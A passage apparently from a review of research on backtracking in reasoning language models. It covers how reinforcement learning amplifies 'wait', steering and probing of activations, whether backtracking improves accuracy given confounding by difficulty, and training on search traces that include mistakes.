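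These results make sense given how the training works. An update can only strengthen text that the model has written. If none of its 16 responses to a question backtracks, there is no backtracking to reward. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation, in which pretraining supplies plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning selects among them.

R1-Zero's base model could reflect, but R1-Zero rarely wrote "wait" early in training and wrote it often by the end. This might be the amplification seen in OLMo-3, starting from a very low level, or it might be closer to the General-Reasoner exception. Kou and colleagues' runs don't settle which, because they covered only English mathematics and stopped at 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion.

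### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can also tie "wait" more closely to errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions that were identical except that one contained a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, these rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

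To separate sensitivity to errors from a general readiness to write "wait", they used a standard measure from signal detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so d′ is 0 if the word is equally likely with and without an error. The model wrote "wait" more readily in general, but d′ also rose from 0.77 to 1.29, meaning its use of the word became more closely tied to actual errors. This is good evidence that training did more than teach the model a verbal habit, at least for planted arithmetic errors in this one training run.

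Some of the growth in reflective text may be a side effect of DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Liu and colleagues point out that a common version of GRPO divides each response's update by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.6, each token gets a push of −0.0006 when the response is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00006 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token, and long responses have more room for backtracking. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong responses stopped getting steadily longer. The formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't include this division, so it is unclear how much the problem affected R1-Zero.

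### Finding a direction and steering with it

The studies described so far rely on text. Others look at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in that space associated with backtracking.

The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations from places where the model is about to backtrack, average them, and subtract the average from a comparison set:

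v = mean(activations before backtracking) − mean(comparison activations)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to an activation h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards backtracking, and a negative α pushes away from it. In a two-dimensional example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (2, 4). Only the first coordinate changes, because the two averages differ only there.

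In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on R1's outputs. They generated 300 traces and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. The most effective vector came from layer 10 of 32. It was taken from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the relevant signal was present before the model wrote "wait".

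They then fed the same traces to the base model and calculated a second vector from its activations. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either vector to the base model had no such effect.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning connects to backtracking. What it represents is unclear. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it isn't just a stored version of those words. It is active through much of the text, and it doesn't predict well by itself when the model will backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect the vector is one of several signals that act together.

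Zhu and colleagues did change base models by steering. They compared activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting vector roughly doubled the length of its answers to MATH problems and made them more accurate. This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' result, but Ward and colleagues added a fixed vector, whereas Zhu and colleagues scaled theirs by how strongly the activation already pointed along it. For base models, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark results also report length and accuracy, not the number of reflections, and a model can write longer and better answers without backtracking.

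### Predicting a backtrack before it appears

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a weighted sum of a model's activations. It reads the activations without changing them. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* compares probes with predictions from visible features of the text. The visible features did fairly well, ranking a backtracking chunk above another chunk up to 80% of the time. The probes were better at both recognising a backtrack in progress and predicting that one would start in the next step.

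The best probe caught 47% of upcoming backtracks at a setting where it raised a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. How useful that is depends on how rare backtracks are. If a trace has 1,000 steps and 50 of them come just before a backtrack, the probe would flag about 24 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so two out of three warnings would be wrong. That is far better than chance, but the probe would still miss more than half of the backtracks.

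*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* tracks how models that reason without text change their answers. It reports that in 72% of cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. These models seem to start with a superficial match and then abandon it. This finding doesn't establish whether R1's written backtracks follow the same pattern.

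### Removing the signal

If an internal signal drives backtracking, removing it should reduce backtracking. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 paper, reports that removing such a signal cut the rate of backtracking by about half without changing accuracy. The result held across several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

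That claim goes further than the experiment supports. Half of the backtracks remained, and they may include the ones that mattered. The average could also have stayed stable because the model got some problems newly right and others newly wrong. And even if backtracking does little in a finished model, it may have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility when discussing reflection in R1-Zero.

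The paper also divides the mechanism in one model into four parts. A "gate" takes input from a "sensor" and from an "evaluator" of whether the reasoning is on course, and an "actuator" then produces the interrupting word. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. How the gate combines its two inputs depends on the subject area, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every area studied.

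This account fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the same direction triggers backtracking in the reasoning model but not in its base model. The base model would have the necessary parts but not the connection between them. However, the reasoning model they studied learned from R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning of its own. If its mechanism is similar, learning to imitate another model's outputs can also create the connection.

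The gate is spread across many directions. Interventions that changed many of them at once could reproduce it, but steering along one or a few could not. Steering with a single vector may therefore trigger backtracking without reproducing the process that normally causes it.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined answer proposals, the points in a trace where the model states a candidate answer and could stop. The three 32-billion-parameter models they studied averaged about eight proposals per trace, but 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. Much of what they call backtracking is therefore verification in the sense used here.

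Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops when some internal measure of confidence is high enough. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected score from the probabilities of the ten digits. They then took activations from 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring cases and found the difference of means:

v(confidence) = mean(high-confidence activations) − mean(low-confidence activations)

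This vector came from stated confidence, not from examples of backtracking, but it controlled how likely the next token after a proposal was to be a word such as "wait" or "but". Pushing towards confidence lowered that probability by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model, and pushing away from confidence raised it by 0.36 to 0.42.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a "commitment" vector from the difference between a trace's last proposal and its earlier ones. It changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did but had little effect on stated confidence. The two vectors were nearly unrelated (average cosine similarity 0.028). Translated into words, the confidence vector for OLMo-3 corresponded to terms such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment vector corresponded to the start of the tag that closes the model's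 thinking. So two quite different vectors can change behaviour in the same way, and the change alone doesn't show which one the model normally relies on.

The effect lasted beyond a single word. Cheng and colleagues restarted traces from a proposal in the middle and steered every later token. Steering towards more confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four proposals, while steering towards less added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. In one example, OLMo-3 had reached the right answer to a competition problem, 107, and then began to express doubt about it. When steered towards confidence, it confirmed 107 and stopped.

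Steering from the start of the trace lowered accuracy somewhat on hard problems. OLMo-3's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or about six responses out of 120. When Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering, the score was 79.2%. They suggest that early steps shape everything after them, so early overconfidence suppresses backtracking when it is most useful. The differences are small, but they are a reason to doubt that backtracking never contributes to the answer.

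### Does the direction matter when nobody steers?

Steering shows that pushing the model's activations along a direction can change what it writes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, or uses it as strongly. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made their model write "wait" more often, though their vector had a larger effect. Their vector also worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones.

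Cheng and colleagues therefore checked unsteered traces as well. They measured how far each activation pointed along the confidence vector and compared that with whether the model stopped. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo-3 and 0.64 for Qwen3, but zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although steering worked on all three. The first two were trained with reinforcement learning, while the third was only trained to imitate R1. Reinforcement learning might link confidence to stopping, but the three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that. A model can also stop without being confident. Some traces end with a comment about how long the model has spent, followed by the best answer it has so far.

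Length can confound comparisons between natural traces, because traces with backtracking tend to be longer. *The Value Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track, sorted 4,550 traces on AIME problems by whether they contained phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake". After 2,000 tokens, 83% of the traces with such phrases were still running, compared with 45% of the others. An internal difference between the two groups could therefore reflect the length of the trace or the difficulty of the problem. Comparing positions within the same trace avoids some of this problem, but a difference between a model's last proposal and its earlier ones could still reflect how far into the trace each one appears.

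Most of this evidence also comes from fairly small models. Ward and colleagues studied one model with 8 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues studied three with 32 billion, and the four-part mechanism comes from a single model. R1 is about twenty times the size of the 32-billion-parameter models, and nobody has yet shown that the same signals control its backtracking.

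## Does backtracking correct errors and improve the answer?

Backtracking corrects some errors, but after a model has stated an answer, it does so much less often than you would expect from the number of times the model writes "wait". Its value before that point is harder to measure because models backtrack more on problems they are likely to get wrong anyway, which skews comparisons between traces that backtrack and traces that don't.

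### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) split each trace at the first proposed answer and counted everything after it as reflection. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of maths problems. A language model picked out every line that stated an answer or was a trivial step away from one, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94% of them.

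Kang and colleagues then compared each proposed answer with the next one in the same trace. In over 90% of cases, the model either gave a right answer twice or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that 84% to 89% of traces contain only one distinct answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and made the final answer 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

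The 2% figure understates how often errors get corrected, because most first answers are already right. On the MATH problems, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 92.2% of the time and its final answer 97.4%, so reflection removed a net two-thirds of the errors. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net reduction of about one error in fifty. Reflection seems to correct slips on easier problems much better than it fixes failed attempts at hard ones. Some of the gain may come from the extraction, though. If the extractor mistook an intermediate number for an answer, the trace would appear to start with an error and then fix it.

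To test how much accuracy is lost when reflection is cut, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first proposed answer and end the thinking there. Qwen3-8B then used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. They then added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help and, if so, let the trace run to its third proposed answer. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

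They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly improved the reasoning before the first answer.

That part of the trace can contain plenty of backtracking, which this method doesn't count. For this reason, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates reflection on a finished answer from reflection during the reasoning. The method can also miss a real correction after the first proposal. It would count the correction in the product-84 trace as a confirmation, because the answer stays at 14.

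### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger changes anywhere in the trace. They define a reasoning shift as a point where the model abandons its initial strategy for a qualitatively different one, which excludes most of the small corrections discussed so far.

They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces from checkpoints saved during training. The tasks were MATH problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, and its judgments agreed well with the majority vote of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). A trace without a verbal cue such as "wait" counted as having no shift, so the method misses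 silent changes of strategy.

Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift. Most of the data came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and its results look very bad for backtracking:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| MATH problems | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

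The last row mostly reflects the mix of tasks. About 83% of all the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, and the model solved almost none of those whether it shifted or not. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than traces without one.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for an "aha moment", which applies to one problem at one checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints must have nearly always failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and traces with a shift must now be more accurate than the model's traces on that problem overall. Only 1.79% of samples passed. They ran R1 on the MATH problems as well, but report very different shift rates for it in different places, 4.96% in one and at most 0.25% in another, so its results say little.

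### Why hard problems distort the comparison

Other comparisons are consistent with the maths row. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted backtracking keywords and found fewer in correct traces than in incorrect ones for every model and benchmark it tested.

But a harder problem gives a model more dead ends to back out of and also makes a wrong answer more likely, so backtracking can be associated with wrong answers without causing any of them. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) found that even correct solutions to programming problems contained more backtracking as the problems got harder.

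It can even help on every problem and still go with failure. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one:

| Problem | Correct without backtracking | Correct with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both | 73 of 100 (73%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

On each problem, accuracy is 10 points higher in traces with backtracking. But in the combined figures, traces with backtracking are right 27% of the time and the others 73%, because nearly all the backtracking happens on the hard problem. Someone who saw only those figures might decide to prevent backtracking. If backtracking causes the 10-point differences, preventing it would lower overall accuracy from 50% to 45%.

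The usual remedy is to compare traces of the same problem. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made this comparison statistically, the gap on maths shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of it came from which problems led to shifts. The advantage on crosswords shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, too small to distinguish from chance in their data.

Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces for each question with ten models and compared each trace with the average for its question. For all ten models, traces with a larger share of failed steps were less likely to be right. For most models, so were traces that spent more of their text on review. The one clear exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did better on maths when it reviewed more. The pattern was most consistent on the harder maths questions.

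Comparing traces on the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but some attempts still go worse than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 traces on one problem make no early error and never backtrack, and 48 of them are right. The other 50 make an early error. Of these, 40 backtrack, and 20 of them reach the right answer, while the 10 that don't backtrack all fail. Backtracking traces are then right 50% of the time (20 of 40) and the others 80% (48 of 60), even though the 20 corrected traces would have failed without backtracking. A comparison within a problem can't separate the harm done by the error from the effect of backtracking.

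The same caution applies to correlations that favour backtracking. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports that the model was 34% more accurate on instances where it switched answers than on the rest, and attributes the difference to the switching. But those may have been questions the model was more likely to get right anyway.

### Early repairs and late clusters

When and how a model backtracks may matter more than how often. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi examined this in their Qwen3-8B traces, which include 100 for each AIME problem. They grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts. The trace quoted earlier, in which a divisibility check fails, contains a burst of four backtracks in consecutive lines, and the model answers 134 when the correct answer is 110.

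They conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success and that late clusters are a bad sign. For backtracks with a severity score of at least 50, on the 2024 problems:

| Measure | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Typical position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words in | about 3,500 words in |
| Bursts of two or more, per trace | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.7% | 9.9% |

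Wrong traces also had more bursts in 11 other pairings of a model with a set of problems, including science questions.

Length explains much of this. The median wrong trace had 14,898 words and the median correct one 5,752, so wrong traces had much more room for bursts. Adjusting for length even reverses the first row, since 2,500 words is over 40% of the way through a typical correct trace, while 3,500 is less than a quarter of the way through a typical wrong one. The last row is the best evidence of the three because it compares traces at the same relative position. Even so, a model that has settled on an answer has little left to retract at the end of its trace, so late backtracking may show only that the model hasn't found an answer it will keep. The averages also pool all the problems from a year, and most of the wrong traces come from the hardest ones.

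Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi then built a filter that predicts failure from the backtracking so far. It had no access to other traces of the same problem, so it couldn't learn which problems were hard. At 2,000 words it discarded 21.7% of the 2024 traces, and the remaining traces were 73.5% accurate, compared with 73.2% for the full set. At 5,000 words it discarded more than half, and accuracy fell to 68.2%. They present the filter as an improvement over discarding every trace longer than 2,000 words, which leaves an accuracy of 10%. But the filter barely raised accuracy even at 2,000 words, so backtracking early in a trace seems to reveal very little about how the trace will end.

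### Experiments that change the backtracking

A better test is to change the backtracking and see what happens to the answer. That way, whether a trace backtracks doesn't depend on the problem or an earlier mistake.

One way to test whether backtracking improves the answer is to suppress it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) stops a model from generating words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability, which tends to be where the model would go on to confirm what it already has. This also shortened the output without hurting performance. But the paper points out that other words can still introduce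 a reflection the model needs, so banning words tests the effect of those words more than the effect of backtracking. *Backtracking is Decorative* removes an internal signal instead. It also found no change in average accuracy, but half of the backtracks remained.

Researchers can also trigger reconsideration. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model finish its answer, then queried it again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across all traces, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of first and second answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and almost zero on Rush Hour. Gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain, meaning that it spread its probabilities over many possible next tokens.

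By contrast, shifts that the models made on their own did not reliably help, even when the models were uncertain. On maths, uncertain traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than uncertain traces without one. But this comparison is also observational, while the gain from triggered reconsideration comes from an experiment. That experiment is closer to older two-round self-correction than to backtracking within a trace, and its second round gives the model another try as well as a reason to reconsider.

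*Reflective Confidence* (2025) separates those two effects by comparing two interventions, each made when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. When the model simply retried from the last sentence, 35.4% of the traces reached the right answer. When a prompt asked it to reflect on its reasoning first, 65.8% did.

Prompting a model to reflect works best when its answer is wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sampled several answers to each question and found that reflection generally helped when most of them were wrong and often hurt when most were right. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks R1 made on its own after answering fixed only five failed answers, all of them formatting errors. It then took 62 cases in which R1 or another reasoning model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong answer. It cut each trace after that answer and asked the model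 to look for the cause, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This led to more corrections, so the models could correct more errors than they did unprompted. But the researchers intervened only on wrong answers, and the models may have inferred from the request that the answer was wrong.

The most precise method is resampling. Researchers fix a trace up to a chosen sentence, generate many continuations that keep the sentence and many that replace it with a new one, and compare the results. Both groups share the same problem and earlier mistakes, so this avoids both kinds of confounding. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to measure how sentences affect one another. In one trace, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of several later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely.

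*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) adds that a model may repeat a step after researchers remove it. The paper therefore resamples until the content is absent from the whole continuation, and only then measures the effect on the answer. Otherwise, removing a "wait" could appear harmless because the model checked the same thing two lines later.

Resampling can also show when further thinking does harm. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took 12 traces that ended wrong but would have been right if the model had answered at an earlier point. It paired them with 12 equally difficult traces that were also right at that point and ended right, then generated eight new continuations from that point in each trace. In the first group, 50% of the continuations lost the right answer, compared with 2.1% in the second. The sample is small, and the 50% figure could plausibly be anywhere from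 28% to 72%, but the gap suggests that some traces are already unstable while the answer is still right.

### Turning down a correct solution

Backtracking helps only if a model gives up wrong steps and keeps right ones. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested whether models keep right steps on AIME 2024 problems. They used two models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate it) and a small one trained with reinforcement learning. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "wait" or "alternatively". At each split, they inserted a full correct solution with its answer, worded as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

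The models often wrote thousands more tokens after the solution, doubted it and sometimes dropped it for a wrong answer. On one problem, none of the models reached the right answer with confidence, even though they had the solution. In one trace, the model settled on the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution, writing "perhaps given the time I have". The researchers saw only two cases in which a model began to accept the solution consistently and finished quickly.

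They don't report how often the models rejected the solution overall, so these cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Checking an unfamiliar solution is also reasonable, and the inserted text may not have read like the model's own. Still, a model that can't recognise a correct solution it is given may also abandon correct solutions of its own.

### Problems that need search

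The case for backtracking is strongest where finding a solution requires trying many possibilities. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with very small models trained from scratch, so the researchers could decide which models would backtrack. One model learned from full records of searches, including dead ends, and searched within a single long trace. The other learned only from correct solutions and generated many separate solutions at test time, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

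With equal computing power, the backtracking model did better than separate attempts on Sudoku. It did worse on CountDown, a game where players combine four given numbers to reach a target, partly because it copied the inefficient search order of its training examples. The scoring also favours separate attempts, because it is based on the assumption that the correct solution can be picked out without extra computing. That assumption is realistic for these two games but not for most maths problems.

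The games also differ in depth. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while the Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells. If a model chooses correctly with probability p at each of n steps, an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.5, the chance is one in eight for three steps but about one in a million for 20. Generating separate attempts quickly becomes impractical as solutions get longer, because no attempt uses information from the ones that failed.

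Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when successive attempts within one trace do better. In their theory, the model marks one step as invalid after each failed attempt, and this makes it less likely to take that step again:

new score of a step = original score − η × (times the model has marked it invalid)

The score determines how likely the step is, and each mark divides its odds by e^η. The theory assumes that:

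- After any correct beginning, the chance of a correct next step is at least γ.
- Once the same earliest mistake has occurred in m failed attempts, the model identifies exactly that mistake with probability at least r.
- The model never resumes from a point it has already rejected.

If there are at most W possible steps at each point, the model finds the solution with probability 1 − δ after a number of attempts that grows roughly as

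nWm + (nW / rη) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

With n = 20, W = 5, m = 1, r = 0.5, η = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 250, compared with about a million for separate attempts. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so 250 is not a forecast, and the growth matters more than the value. Doubling the solution to 40 steps roughly doubles the 250 but raises the million to about a trillion.

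Finding the earliest mistake shortens the search because rejecting an early step rules out everything that could follow from it. If the model finds only mistakes in the second half of each attempt until it has eliminated them all, its chance of a correct first step doesn't improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 when n is 20. Wrongly rejecting correct steps also slows the search, but the delay grows only in proportion to how often this happens. Reinforcing steps that seem right is riskier, because strengthening a wrong step directly lowers the chance of success.

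The theory also assumes that the search stops as soon as the model produces a correct solution. A real model has to recognise that solution and keep it, which Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues' models sometimes failed to do.

Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory. Qwen3-4B often located a planted error exactly, though it sometimes pointed to a later step. They also took traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and estimated the chance of success at successive points by generating new continuations. In traces that ended correctly, most self-corrections changed that chance very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. Some large gains were bound to appear because these traces were chosen for their success. But if a few corrections produce most of the improvement, backtracking can matter a lot on some problems and still look nearly useless on average. Many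 of the failed traces violated the theory's third assumption, because the model kept returning to steps it had already rejected.

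## Is it better to train on finished derivations or on attempts with mistakes in them?

Written solutions usually leave out the failed attempts. People delete the mistakes they find while writing a proof, so a model that learns from finished text mostly gets examples of correct steps following correct steps. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from a record of the search that includes the dead ends.

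They used the number game Countdown. If the four numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18, a clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A search record for the same problem lists about 30 intermediate results, switching between branches, before reaching 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

One model learned from search records for 500,000 problems, produced by twelve simple search strategies, and another learned from clean solutions to the same problems. Only 57% of the search records reached the target, so the first model had 285,000 correct solutions and the second had 500,000. The first model still solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the second.

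The researchers also had the first model attempt training problems and fine-tuned it on its correct traces. After three rounds, it solved about 5% more of the test problems. Models further trained in this way, or by reinforcement learning, solved about 36% of the training problems on which the original search had failed. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

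The record of a failed search contains no solution, which limits what a model can learn from it. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) repairs such records by inserting the next correct intermediate step at a suitable point, cutting what came after, and having the model continue from there. The remaining exploration provides context for each correct step, and the result still resembles the model's own writing.

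### Should the model learn to predict the mistakes?

Training on text makes each token in the text more likely, given the tokens before it. If the text contains mistakes, the obvious worry is that the model will learn to make them. Loss masking is one way to prevent this. The loss, which training tries to reduce, becomes

loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for tokens in a wrong step and 1 for all others. The wrong step stays in the input, but nothing pushes the model to write it. In the product-84 trace, masking step 2 would mean that the model doesn't learn to propose {2, 2, 3, 7}, but does learn to object once that set is on the page.

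Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether masking is necessary. They used program-generated school maths problems in which each step defines a quantity and calculates it. The typical error is to start on a quantity before the values it depends on are known. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers inserted such an error, followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back". Every model they pretrained from scratch was trained on the same number of tokens, so the ones with mistakes in their data had fewer problems to learn from.

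A model pretrained without mistakes averaged 91.8% across the test sets. The others compare as follows:

| How the model learned from mistakes | Mistake rate | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pretraining | 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Clean pretraining, then the smallest low-rank fine-tuning | 0.2 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Clean pretraining, then the best low-rank fine-tuning | 0.2 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
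| Clean pretraining, then full training on as many tokens again | 0.2 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

In pretraining, masking made almost no difference, and training on more mistakes gave better results. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% with a mistake rate of 0.5.

Training on mistakes did not make the models error-prone, because correct steps were still the most likely continuations. Suppose that at some point 2 quantities are ready to calculate and 8 are not. With a mistake rate of 0.5, each of the 2 correct choices has a probability of 25%, while each of the 8 wrong ones has about 6%. A model that favours the most likely continuation will therefore choose correctly. Without masking, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average at a mistake rate of 0.2, and two to four times at a rate of 0.5. Masking reduced the number at the higher rate.

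Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, was much less effective. Its smallest version made the model worse than the clean one, and masking did matter there. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill that requires large changes to the model. Detecting errors is easier. A lightly fine-tuned version of the clean model could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But using this detector to reject bad steps and have the model try again raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to about 80%.

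These mistakes are much simpler than those in R1's traces. The model names the wrong quantity and goes back before calculating anything, so no later step depends on the error. Because a program inserted the mistakes, it was also clear which tokens to mask. In a natural trace, someone would first have to decide which steps are wrong.

Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, which can be made without understanding the problem. They copied the name of a quantity from later in a correct solution, inserted it earlier and added the marker. This worked well at a rate of 0.1, with an average accuracy of 95.5%. At 0.5, accuracy fell to about 75%, although genuine mistakes at the same rate had given the best results. Some of the copied quantities could already be calculated where they were inserted, so the model may have been learning to abandon correct steps.

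### One long search or many short attempts?

The *Stream of Search* comparison gave the search model a large advantage. The search model could try many combinations in one long trace and counted as successful if a correct path appeared anywhere in it, while the other model wrote a single short solution. Qin and colleagues removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same computing budget, and found that search traces worked better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown.

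The same compute budget covers fewer tokens when they come in long traces than when they come in short solutions. The model compares each token with itself and every earlier token in the same text, so a text of T tokens needs T(T + 1)/2 comparisons. A single trace of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million, while forty solutions of 100 tokens each need only about 200,000 in total. These comparisons are only part of the compute used in training.

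The search program that produced the CountDown traces solved only 57% of the problems, and training a model to imitate it limited the model's performance. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, although it did help the model trained on clean solutions. Mixing traces from 32 search strategies helped somewhat, but not enough to overtake the model trained on clean solutions.

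The traces were also too detailed. When Qin and colleagues left out the last step of each search branch, so that the model had to work it out internally, the model solved 124 of 200 test problems instead of 102, roughly as many as the clean model.

The researchers changed the search depth of each game to test whether depth explained the games' different results. They made CountDown deeper by joining two games, so that the player had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The clean model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The search model's lead shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear for those with 17 million.

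Reinforcement learning on the same CountDown problems then raised the search model's accuracy to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from. The clean model got much better at solving problems on the first attempt, with 82 of 200 correct, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones no longer helped much. Learning from dead ends had left the search model with more room to improve, even though it started behind.

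### A gain of 40 points, and where it comes from

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of over 40 percentage points on Countdown compared with training on optimal solutions. Most of that gain depends on how the model generates its answers.

They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on equal amounts of correct solutions and deliberately broken ones. A broken example has a correct beginning, one wrong step, and a marker meaning "backtrack". They masked the wrong step. To answer a question, the method samples several continuations and sets aside those that contain the marker. It can then delete the last step from some of those set aside and have the model try again. Finally, it picks the candidate with the highest average probability per token.

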